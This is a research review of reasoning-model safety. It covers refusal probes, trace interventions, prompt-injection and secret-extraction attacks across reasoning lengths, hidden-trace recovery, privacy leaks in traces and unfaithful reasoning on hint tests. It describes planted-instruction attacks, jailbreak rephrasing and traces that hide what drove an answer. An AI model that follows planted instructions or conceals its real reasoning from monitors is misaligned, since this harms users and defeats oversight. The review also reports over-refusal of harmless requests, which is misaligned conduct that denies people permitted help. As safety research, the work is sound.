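If a model usually writes a justification before complying with a harmful request, a monitor could detect the justification and stop the model there. To find out how traces turn harmful, Kakkar and colleagues labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 harmful or partly harmful traces. The traces came from the distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 32B, QwQ-32B and OpenThinker-7B, an open model from the *OpenThoughts* project. Eight people labelled 691 sentences with good agreement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set using their labels as examples.

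The 16 labels cover sentences that justify complying (for example, by assuming the user means well), sentences that carry out the harmful task, sentences that raise a risk or suggest a safer option, and neutral sentences. Kakkar and colleagues located the first sentence that began the harmful task and looked at the five sentences on either side. In 70% of the traces that contained such a sentence, the five sentences before it included neither a safety concern nor a justification. A justification or similar step came shortly before the harmful task in about 25% of the 8-billion-parameter distilled model's traces and 16% of OpenThinker's.

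The harm also starts fairly early. Sentences that carry out the task make up 60.5% of the sentences in the set, so at most 39.5% can come before the first of them. A limit that cuts a trace near its end would therefore leave most of the harmful material, and a monitor that waits for the model to reverse a refusal would miss most of these cases.

The 70% figure depends on the five-sentence window, because a safety concern raised ten sentences earlier doesn't count. The set also contains only traces that turned out harmful, so it can't show how often a model that raises a concern goes on to refuse, or whether traces that end in a refusal contain more such concerns. Someone designing a monitor would need both figures to set its threshold.

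## How early a reasoning model settles on refusing

In most of the harmful traces that Kakkar and colleagues labelled, the model began the harmful task without raising a concern or justifying compliance immediately beforehand. Whether it would comply may have been settled before it wrote anything. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora of Princeton University looked for signs of this in four open reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo-3-7B-Think, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

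Each model received 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 of them jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, and 2,885 harmless prompts from sets that test for over-refusal. Four safety classifiers judged each final answer without the reasoning trace. An answer counted as a refusal if at least three of them agreed.

### Reading the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They used the activations at the first token of each trace, when the model had read the whole prompt but written almost nothing. They then tested the probe on prompts that were not in its training data.

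The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a random trace that ended in refusal than to a random one that ended in compliance. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. When a cut-off was used to turn the scores into yes-or-no predictions, accuracy was 76% to 88%, averaged over refusals and compliances.

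The signal appears as the model finishes reading the prompt, since probes at 20 points along the prompt did poorly until the last few positions. The first word of the trace does not explain the signal, because a classifier given only that word scored between 0.50 and 0.60.

The team also measured how far apart the two outcomes lie at each point t of the trace:

$$J(t)=\frac{\lVert \mu_R(t)-\mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}$$

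Here μ_R and μ_C are the average activations in traces that ended in refusal and in compliance, and the denominator is the variance within the two groups. J starts high, falls through the middle of the trace and rises again at the end. Five other models showed the same pattern, including the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama and a Qwen3 model trained on traces from R1-0528. The team did not test R1 itself.

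Earlier work had found a similar signal slightly later in the trace. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) trained a probe on activations from the trace. Even from early segments, the probe predicted the safety of the final answer more accurately than people or strong language models reading the text. Outside safety, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes models that keep reasoning after a probe can already predict their answer. Ri and colleagues report that this effect is much weaker on hard questions.

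### Predictable but not necessarily fixed

Accurately predicting an outcome does not show that the model's reasoning has no effect on it. Someone who knows a model's past results could look at a mathematics problem and guess whether the model will solve it, even though the model works out the solution in its reasoning trace.

Some of the probe's success may come from easily detected differences between prompts. For example, gpt-oss-20b refused 58.1% of the harmless prompts in one collection and 3.0% in another, so a probe that recognised only the collection would predict refusals better than chance. The control used the first word of the trace, but a classifier trained on the wording of the prompt would have been a more useful comparison.

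The probe might also detect that a request is harmful without detecting what the model will do about it, since a model can recognize harm and still comply. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) used a method that puts a medical model's internal state into words as it reads. A safety concern appeared during reading in 11 of 14 requests that the model went on to refuse and in none of 20 harmless ones. Language of refusal appeared during reading in only 5 of the 14, but in all 14 once the model began to write. In six other cases, the same concerns appeared and the model complied anyway. These samples are small, but a larger test of R1-0528 points the same way. In the *FlagEval Findings Report*, the model recognized that the request was controversial in all of its traces on harmful prompts, yet 31.9% of its answers contained enough detail to be useful for harm.

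The Princeton probe must detect more than whether a request is harmful, though. Its AUROC was 0.90 to 0.97 with harmful and harmless prompts pooled, so the range of 0.84 to 0.95 seems to describe each kind separately. Among harmful prompts alone, knowing that a request is harmful would not help to separate refusals from compliances.

### Cutting the trace after its first fifth

To find out when the outcome is fixed, researchers have to interfere with the trace. Ri and colleagues drew eight traces for each prompt, cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from every cut. If q is the share of refusals among the eight, their measure of disagreement is the average of

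$$4q(1-q)$$

The score is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Answers decided by coin toss would average 0.875, because eight tosses often split unevenly. All four models scored below 0.2 at the 20% cut, and even lower at later cuts. A score of 0.2 could mean that the answers were decided by coin toss at 23% of the cuts and unanimous at the rest, or that about 6% of the answers at every cut differed from the majority.

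So a model that has written a fifth of its trace is nearly always committed, but it may not have been committed at the first token. Two traces for the same prompt might end differently because of their opening sentences, and a measure calculated separately for each cut can't detect this. Eight answers from an early cut can also agree and still differ from the answer that the full trace would have produced. Most of the models complied more often as the team let them use more of the trace, so some verdicts did change later.

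They also blocked the closing marker, which forced the models to reason past their natural stopping point. This made little difference to harmful compliance or over-refusal. MoreThink, which adds "Wait", made distilled R1 models up to 32 points safer. Blocking the marker lengthens the trace without hinting that anything is wrong, so the comparison suggests that the hint in "Wait" mattered more than the extra length. However, the two experiments used different models and prompts.

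Traces often look more deliberative than this. Three language models labelled each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, towards compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces changed direction at least once. For each change, the team sampled 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already went one way. All three labellers agreed on only 64.4% of sentences, so some of the changes without an effect may be labelling errors. When a change did have an effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the sentences leaned. Deliberation therefore rarely changes the outcome in these models.

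### The same model with reasoning on and off

The most practical test is to compare a model's decisions with and without reasoning. Ri and colleagues sampled 32 answers per prompt in each condition and took the majority outcome, which was the same in both conditions for between 70% and 97% of prompts. Some of that stability is unavoidable, because a model would refuse or answer some prompts every time. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful prompts and refused only 6.0% of the harmless ones.

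When reasoning changed the outcome, it mostly made Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 comply more with both harmful and harmless requests. It made gpt-oss-20b refuse more of both. No model became better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a Huawei study of 32 open models. On one set of harmful prompts, four models that can switch reasoning on and off gave unsafe responses 16.3% of the time with reasoning and 9.3% without. But the study, like Jiang and colleagues', counts a response as unsafe even if only its reasoning trace is unsafe. Judged on answers alone, the rate with reasoning was 10.8%, which reduces the gap from 7 points to 1.5. The effect also varied by model. Reasoning raised the rate of unsafe answers from 7.0% to 13.3% in Qwen3-32B and lowered it from 14.9% to 9.1% in GLM-4.5-Air,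 a model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

The same study has evidence that a trace can undo a bad start. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's response in a tone that assumed compliance. With reasoning on, 32.5% of responses from nine models were unsafe in the trace or the answer, but only 16.6% had an unsafe answer, so about 16% had an unsafe trace and a safe answer. On another set of harmful prompts, gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe responses to this attack 35.2% of the time without reasoning and never with it.

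In FlagEval's comparisons, the result varies considerably with the model and the type of prompt. The table gives the share of harmful responses to 120 direct requests and 96 jailbreaks for three other models, alongside the DeepSeek-V3.1 figures given earlier.

| Model | Direct, reasoning off | Direct, reasoning on | Jailbreak, reasoning off | Jailbreak, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
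| Qwen3-235B | 12.5% | 30.0% | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.3% | 32.5% | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1's improvement amounts to two direct requests and nine jailbreaks. With samples this small, the margin of error on the jailbreak difference is about 13 points, so V3.1 may not have improved at all. The larger changes in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did worse with reasoning on direct requests and much better on jailbreaks, are unlikely to be due to chance.

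Reasoning may affect the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), turning reasoning on changed the refusal rate by at most 1.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. In Qwen3-32B, refusals without explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9%, and refusals on ethical grounds became more common.

### When the model has to infer the harm

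These tests mostly use prompts that contain the harmful request, even if a jailbreak disguises it. Reasoning might be more useful to a model when no single passage contains the request. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, split each of 100 harmful requests into two to four incomplete fragments. They scattered the fragments through up to 64,000 tokens of text from books, then asked the model to describe the complete procedure.

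A response counted as safe unless it fully served the harmful purpose. On average, 15 models responded safely 95% of the time when the request appeared whole in a long text, but 42% of the time when it appeared in fragments. The models could generally piece the fragments together. For example, gpt-oss-20b correctly reconstructed 95% to 100% of harmless procedures split in the same way.

Giving gpt-oss-120b more reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it reasons, made it much safer:

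| Text around the fragments | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% safe | 91% safe | 92% safe |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% safe | 40% safe | 63% safe |

In the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with 16,000 tokens of surrounding text, the average trace grew from 311 characters at low effort to 3,884 at high effort, while the share of responses in which the model failed to recognise the harm fell from 72.7% to 13.0%. This is the best evidence in this area that longer reasoning can improve a model's decision. At low effort the trace is only a few sentences long, which leaves little room to combine the fragments and judge the result.

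There are two reasons for caution. Fu and colleagues varied effort only in the gpt-oss family, and gpt-oss-20b was the one model in the Princeton study that refused more of everything with reasoning on. Fu and colleagues also didn't report how often the models refused harmless fragments at each level of effort, so part of the gain may be a general tendency to refuse. Running the first-token probe on these prompts would show whether the outcome is still predictable when the pieces are harmful only in combination.

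### Forcing the decision to the start

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the opening of a trace changes the outcome in two distilled R1 models. They first identified directions in the activations that are associated with refusal in ordinary models from the same families. On harmful prompts, the distilled models' activations resembled those of the ordinary models while processing the prompt, then shifted away from refusal at the first token of the trace. This shift was far larger in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model than in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the Qwen model complied with more harmful requests, so the shift can't fully explain unsafe answers.

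Forcing the trace to open with one safety-related token, such as "Safety", cut harmful compliance on StrongReject from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama model. Longer openings, of up to eight tokens, gave no consistent further reduction. Since changing a single token reverses the outcome in many cases, the outcome is not fixed when the model finishes reading the prompt, even if a probe can predict it well at that point. The comparison included no neutral opening, so part of the effect may come simply from replacing the models' usual "Okay".

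Setting the start of the trace also increases over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of setting it: an eight-token sentence about thinking of safety first, a single artificial token they trained for the purpose, and SafePath, which trains the model to open with such a sentence. They also tested STAR-1, which fine-tunes the model on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety. Each cell shows harmful compliance on StrongReject, then over-refusal on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

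| Method | Distilled Qwen 7B | Distilled Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% / 13.2% | 37.3% / 5.2% |
| Safety sentence | 24.6% / 38.0% | 10.5% / 22.4% |
| Trained token | 4.8% / 37.2% | 2.2% / 11.6% |
| SafePath | 6.4% / 54.8% | 2.6% / 74.8% |
| STAR-1 | 0.2% / 41.6% | 0.3% / 25.2% |

The trained token did best on the Llama model, but the model still complied with 23.2% of WildJailbreak prompts. Placing the token at the front of the prompt instead of the start of the trace made both models less safe than they were without it.

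Over-refusal rates are hard to compare between studies. For the same unmodified 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen on XSTest, Yang and colleagues report 13.2%, Fu and colleagues 1.6% and a third team 4.4%. Every study that tested for an increase after safety training found a large one. Fu's team measured rates of 41.2% with SafePath and 36.4% with STAR-1. With both methods the model refused every explicit request, but it gave unsafe responses to fragments 18% of the time with SafePath and 45% with STAR-1.

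Chen and colleagues, who trained models to settle on refusal before the trace begins, report a smaller increase in refusals of harmless requests. The rate rose from 4.0% to 11.4% in the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen and from 7.8% to 8.8% in the 14-billion model. But they drew the harmless requests from a general set of everyday instructions, which are much easier to recognise as harmless than XSTest's questions. The pre-trace signal seems to matter, since the 7-billion model complied with 53.6% of WildJailbreak prompts after the same training without it, against 18.8% with it.

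Training a model to refuse immediately, with a fixed reasoning trace, can make it refuse harmless requests too. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters trained this way refused 83.6% of XSTest's harmless questions.

### Reminders during the trace

Other methods leave the opening unchanged and interrupt the model later. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how uncertain the model was about its next token at the end of each line. When uncertainty fell below a threshold, which they took as a sign that the model was committing itself, they inserted a sentence asking whether the request might be harmful, at most once per trace.

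In the 7-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model, the reminder raised the share of safe answers from 53% to 90% on one set of harmful requests and from 45% to 90.5% on HarmBench. Refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose from 4.4% to 19.2%, and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 88.4% to 86.2%. Always inserting the reminder at a fixed place in the trace instead made every answer on the first set safe, but refusals of harmless questions reached 31.6% and accuracy on MATH500 fell to 79.6%.

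Ri and colleagues tested both the safety sentence and a version of these reminders on their four models. Each table cell again gives harmful compliance followed by over-refusal, on their harder prompts.

| Model | No defence | Safety sentence | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 80.8% / 11.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 32.5% / 44.9% |
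| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 33.3% / 70.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 21.3% / 49.2% |

None of the nine defences they tried, including six that retrain the model, lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any model. They conclude that the defences mostly make models refuse more, rather than helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This fits Phi-4, where the safety sentence prevented harmful answers to 15% of harmful prompts but caused refusals on another 33% of harmless ones. It fits Qwen3-8B less well, since the same sentence cut harmful compliance by 19 points and raised over-refusal by 8.

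The reminders and safety sentences did not make the models deliberate more, either. In Olmo, the safety sentence cut changes of direction per trace by 61%, and those that affected the answer by 85%.

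## Attacks on models whose reasoning is hidden or visible

In most of the safety tests so far, the user asked for harmful content. An attacker can also use a model against the people it works for, by planting instructions in a web page it reads or by getting it to reveal a password in its prompt. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that o1 usually resisted attacks better when it reasoned for longer. They judged whether attacks succeeded by o1's final answers, but anyone who runs R1 or another open model can also read its reasoning trace.

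### Longer reasoning in o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned, without training them against the attacks. In the basic test, the prompt contained a mathematics problem, a marked passage and an instruction to ignore that passage. The attacker could write anything in the passage, and tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the right answer or multiply it by seven. In another test, the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model needed for its answer.

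For an attack of a given strength, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the reasoning grew longer. The trend was similar when forty human testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. On average, they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the three middle levels and 22.6 at the highest, so the improvement was not steady.

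Longer reasoning didn't help when the rule was unclear. An automated attacker that rephrased harmful requests succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning length. Many of its versions no longer showed any harmful intent, so answering them arguably broke no rule. A little reasoning could even help the attacker, because at the shortest lengths o1 often failed to carry out the planted instruction to multiply by seven. The success rate therefore rose before it fell as reasoning grew longer.

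Attackers can also target reasoning length. One prompt made o1-mini reason much less, which made it easier to attack, though o1-preview was more resistant. Higher reasoning settings made o1 safer on average, but at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of traces than in those of median length. Zaremba and colleagues call this pattern in long traces "nerd sniping", because the model gets stuck in an unproductive line of reasoning.

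Images were another exception. Attacks using pictures altered to make a model misidentify an object succeeded 46% of the time against a version of o1 that reads images, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose that extra reasoning helps only if the model can already interpret the attacked input well enough to follow its instructions.

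They tested this on an open image-reading model built on gpt-oss-20b. Longer reasoning made the model only slightly more robust at first, but significantly more robust after they retrained its image component on attacked pictures. In one example, the retrained model wrote 2,048 tokens about a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a distinctive snout, and noted the snout 28 times. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent and answered wrongly.

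### Twelve open models

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, published in July 2025 by Tong Wu and colleagues, extended the question to 12 open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Three came from DeepSeek: distilled Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on traces from R1-0528. Two were distilled R1 models with STAR-1 safety training. The others were four Qwen3 models, QwQ-32B and two of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models. The study did not include R1 itself.

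The team used budget forcing to set the length of each trace, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, and ran three tests:

- **Injected instructions.** Each of 500 prompts gave the model a task and a passage of data with an unrelated question planted in it. In one, the task was to interpret a statute, and the passage ended by asking what a book is mainly made of. The model passed if it ignored the planted question.
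- **Extraction of a secret.** Each of 570 prompts contained a secret phrase and a message from a user trying to obtain it. The model passed if it did not reveal the phrase.
- **Harmful requests.** The model received 450 requests in 45 categories and passed if it refused. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses.

The team scored each test twice, once on the final answer and once on the trace alone. The table shows their reported pass rates for particular models as the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

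| Test | Final answer | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | QwQ-32B: about 35% → 75% | Distilled Qwen 14B: about 90% → under 20% |
| Extraction of a secret | QwQ-32B: about 60% → 80% | Distilled Qwen 14B: down about 60 points |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B: about 70% throughout | Down 20 to 40 points across models |

Judged by their final answers, the open models behaved much like o1. More reasoning made them better at ignoring planted instructions and keeping secrets, but made little difference to how they handled harmful requests. Tong Wu and colleagues suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to settle. But the prompts in the injection and extraction tests, unlike the harmful requests, also explicitly told the model not to follow instructions in the data or reveal secrets, which gave it a rule to find and apply as it reasoned.

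Some of the rise from 35% to 75% may only be recovery from the cut, as in other experiments that cut traces short, so it doesn't measure how much a model gains by reasoning past its natural stopping point.

Other studies disagree about harmful requests. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that higher reasoning effort gave gpt-oss no added protection, which fits the flat result. Chen and colleagues found that three distilled R1 models became less safe with longer traces. On StrongReject, harmful compliance fell almost steadily as they lowered the reasoning limit from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten. On WildJailbreak, compliance stayed high between 1,024 and 32 tokens and fell sharply only when almost no reasoning was left. That drop wouldn't show up in a study that starts at 100 tokens, but this can't explain the difference on StrongReject.

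### Judging the trace

The pass rate fell on all three tests when the team judged the traces. A trace failed if it contained malicious material, whatever the final answer was. For example, a trace failed if the model wrote out the secret while reasoning that it must not reveal it, even though the answer passed.

The paper explains the fall with a simple bound. Let p_i be the chance that token i is malicious, given that no earlier token was. A trace of L tokens stays clean only if every token does, so the chance of a clean trace is the product of the factors 1 − p_i. If each p_i is at least some small number p, every factor is at most 1 − p, and therefore

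$$\Pr(\text{at least one malicious token}) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{L}(1-p_i) \;\ge\; 1-(1-p)^L$$

With p = 0.0001, or one token in 10,000, the bound is about 1% for a 100-token trace and about 80% for a 16,000-token trace.

The tokens don't have to be independent, but the risk at each token must be at least p, whatever came before it. This is a strong assumption, because once a trace has settled on refusal and is repeating the reasons, the chance of anything malicious may be almost zero. If all the risk came in the first 100 tokens, making the trace longer than that would not make it more dangerous. The bound also counts a single token as the harm, but useful instructions for a crime take many sentences.

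The measurements suggest that the risk per token is higher early in a trace. The 14-billion distilled model failed the injection test in about 10% of traces at 100 tokens, a risk of about 0.001 per token. At that rate, more than 99% of traces would fail by 5,000 tokens. If 20% still passed at 16,000, the average risk per token after the first 100 was only about a tenth as high. Models may be most likely to repeat a planted question or a secret early on, when they restate the prompt. Or some prompts may be much riskier than others, and most of their traces would fail early.

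Much of the result also follows from the definition. A long trace contains everything in its first 100 tokens, so if a check searches the whole trace for a secret phrase, extending the trace can turn a pass into a fail but never a fail into a pass. The pass rate on the extraction test therefore could not rise as traces grew longer, and the experiment could only show how fast it fell.

The harmful requests are a better test because a judge decided whether the text complied, and more reasoning could in principle have made a trace look more like a refusal. The pass rate still fell on these requests, although by less. Part of that fall is also due to length, since a 100-token trace has little room for harmful detail.

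### What the attacker wants

Tong Wu and colleagues point out that the practical danger depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who plants instructions in a document usually wants to change the model's final answer or action, so it doesn't help them if the model considers the instructions in its trace and then rejects them. The steepest fall in the table, from about 90% to under 20%, is therefore among the least worrying. An attacker who wants a secret succeeds as soon as it appears anywhere they can read. Harmful requests are similar, because a trace can contain usable instructions even when the model then refuses, as tests of R1 by DeepSeek and by Jiang and colleagues found.

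Green, Gubri and colleagues (*Leaky Thoughts*, 2025) found the same split between answers and traces for personal data. They gave models the profile of an invented user and a task, such as booking a restaurant table, then asked for one item from the profile, such as the user's age. The model had to decide whether sharing the item was appropriate, and the prompt told it to use placeholders instead of real values in its trace.

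The experiment used budget forcing on the 14-billion-parameter distilled Qwen, the 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama and QwQ-32B. When the reasoning budget rose from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers that protected private data rose by 9.85 percentage points on average, while the share of traces that used private data rose by 12.35 points.

The models also became less willing to share items that they should have shared, by 7.8 points in the distilled Qwen and 3.5 points in the distilled Llama. The better protection therefore came partly from general caution, similar to the over-refusal that safety training causes. Green and colleagues suggest that each added "Wait" prompts the model to reconsider its decision to share.

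With its trace length unchanged, R1 used placeholders in only 5.4% of its traces, the highest rate among eight reasoning models, and about half of its traces contained private data. In a reading of 100 leaking traces from several models, the most common cause, at 74.8%, was that the model wrote down the value it had been asked for. This supports the idea that much of the risk arises when a model first recalls the secret, rather than evenly throughout the trace. Replacing private values with placeholders before the model answered improved privacy by 3.1 points on average but cut appropriate sharing by 8.1 points.

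### Limits of hiding the trace

Hiding a model's reasoning traces, as OpenAI did with o1, doesn't prevent harm from actions the model takes while it reasons. Some newer models call tools, such as a search engine or a program that controls a device, in the middle of a trace. If planted instructions trigger such a call, the harm occurs immediately, whatever the model concludes later. For these models, it makes sense to count a failure anywhere in the trace.

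Tong Wu and colleagues simulated tool calls during reasoning with 750 prompts in which planted text tried to trigger a particular function. Phi-4-Reasoning resisted every attempt with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% with 8,000. The open models they used had no built-in way to call tools while reasoning, so the team described one in the prompt. The result is a proof of concept, and models trained to use tools may behave differently.

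Attackers can also recover hidden traces. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI, participants exposed the reasoning of both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes later work that recovered hidden reasoning from newer frontier models. Reasoning can also leak without an attack when the model fails to separate it from the answer. Green and colleagues found that 6.0% of R1's final answers contained further reasoning.

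Showing users a summary instead of the trace can still leak secrets. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) told models to reveal information only to users who gave the right password. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never disclosed the password in its answers, but the summaries of its reasoning often did. Turning on reasoning did not reliably improve the Qwen3 models, and the 8-billion-parameter model became more than seven points worse at turning away users without the password. However, the researchers capped the output of reasoning models at 400 tokens, so these results provide little evidence about long reasoning.

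Hiding the trace also removes one place where a user might notice that an attack has worked. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a contest in which an attack usually had to make a model do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final response. Participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers doubt that users could check long traces in practice. Most of the models ran with reasoning off, so the contest provides no evidence about the effect of length.

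### Tests on newer models

The 2026 tests of closed models found that more reasoning can help, but they differ on how much. In *CAVEAT* (2026), models shopped on websites designed to steer them towards worse purchases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time at low effort and 90.0% at high effort. The older GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% at low effort to 50.0% at medium, then levelled off at 48.3%. By contrast, *Climbing the Hill* (2026) found that higher effort only slightly reduced the success of planted instructions against GPT-5.6-Terra. The attacker was a model trained to defeat GPT-5.6-Terra, so extra reasoning may help less against a determined attacker.

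Evidence on newer open models mostly compares reasoning on with reasoning off. Such comparisons can be unstable. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) reports a small test of planted instructions on Sarvam-105B. In the pilot, attacks succeeded in 5 of 12 cases without reasoning and 1 of 11 with it. In the follow-up, they succeeded in 2 of 12 cases without reasoning and 3 of 12 with it.

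The finding that reasoning traces leak information missing from the final answers has held up better. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), whose tests included GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, examined 629 runs in which a model leaked protected information. In 20.8% of them, the leak appeared only in the trace. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports that turning on reasoning reduced leaks in the final answers of four models from 89.4% to 81.4%, but the traces leaked some conclusions that the answers did not.

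The most detailed of these tests, *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026), put three invented people's records in a model's prompt, with a rule against disclosing one person's data to another. It tested four open model families that can reason: Qwen3, Olmo 3, Google's Gemma 4 and the Swiss model Apertus. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, protected data appeared in the reasoning trace but not in the answer.

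With reasoning, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that leaked personal data fell from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked data in either the answer or the reasoning trace. For the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, reasoning raised the share of answers that leaked from 69% to 79%. The larger Gemma 4 model leaked data in only 3% of replies, counting both traces and answers, so reasoning models do not necessarily leak often. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

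Otroshi Shahreza also found that reasoning can help a model give away a secret without writing it in the answer. Some questions were about facts worked out from a record, such as the age difference between the user and another person. To rule out lucky guesses, Otroshi Shahreza asked each question twice, changing one detail in the records so that the correct answer changed. Turning reasoning on reduced Qwen3-32B's leaks in response to direct requests from 13% to 1%, but raised the share of pairs in which it answered both versions correctly from 25% to 69%.

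A refusal can reveal private information. When asked whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3-32B with reasoning on refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. It answered "no" for most of the others without a diagnosis. The model had checked the record in its trace before deciding to refuse, so a user who saw only the answers could still learn a good deal about the diagnosis.

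## Whether longer reasoning is more faithful

Checking a reasoning trace for an attack, a leak or a bad motive depends on the trace's faithfulness, the degree to which it shows what actually determined the answer. A longer trace has more room for the real reason, but also for a plausible argument that replaces it. Researchers can't directly observe a model's real reasons, so most studies plant one and check whether it appears in the trace.

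### The hint test

In the hint test, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a cue that points to one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers A the first time and B the second, the cue probably caused the switch. A judge, usually another language model, then reads the second response and decides whether the model acknowledged the cue's influence. The acknowledgement rate is the share of switched answers with such an acknowledgement.

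Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and the cue always points to an option the model didn't choose without it. With the cue, the model switches to that option on 180 questions. The judge finds that 72 of those 180 responses credit the cue, so the rate is 72/180, or 40%. The other 820 responses don't count, even if some discuss the professor at length, because the model didn't switch to the cued option.

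Some answers would have switched without the cue, and a faithful trace would not credit the cue for those switches. To estimate how common they are, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a neutral phrase, "Please answer this question:", before their questions, and R1 changed 1.3% of its answers. The professor cue moved 18.7% of R1's answers to the cued option, so chance could explain about 7% of those switches. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", only 4.5% of answers switched, and chance could explain more than a quarter of those switches.

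The test also covers only one part of faithfulness. A model could acknowledge every planted cue and still leave out other things that shaped its answers.

### R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3

Chua and Evans ran the test in January 2025, comparing R1 with V3 using seven cues on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. The judge counted a response only if it made clear that the professor's opinion had changed the choice, so repeating the opinion wasn't enough. Lengths in the table are medians in characters.

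| Cue | R1 acknowledged | V3 acknowledged | R1 length | V3 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 59.4% | 6.5% | 3,394 | 1,619 |
| A black square beside one option | 25.2% | 0.8% | 2,562 | 1,425 |
| A white square beside one option | 22.2% | 2.3% | 2,342 | 1,438 |
| A long argument for one option | 34.1% | 0.0% | 2,526 | 1,804 |
| An answer inserted as the model's own | 6.4% | 0.0% | 3,077 | 1,531 |
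| A worked example with the wrong answer | 25.4% | 0.0% | 2,251 | 1,247 |
| "Are you sure?" from the user | 0.0% | 0.0% | 675 | 1,739 |

Other reasoning models resembled R1. On the professor cue, QwQ-32B-Preview reached 46.9% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 68.2%, while the best of seven ordinary models reached 13.0%. The 70-billion-parameter distilled Llama acknowledged the professor 48% of the time, so a model can pick up much of this behaviour by imitating R1's traces. But it did much worse than R1 on the black squares, at 9%, and the smaller distilled models tended to be less faithful.

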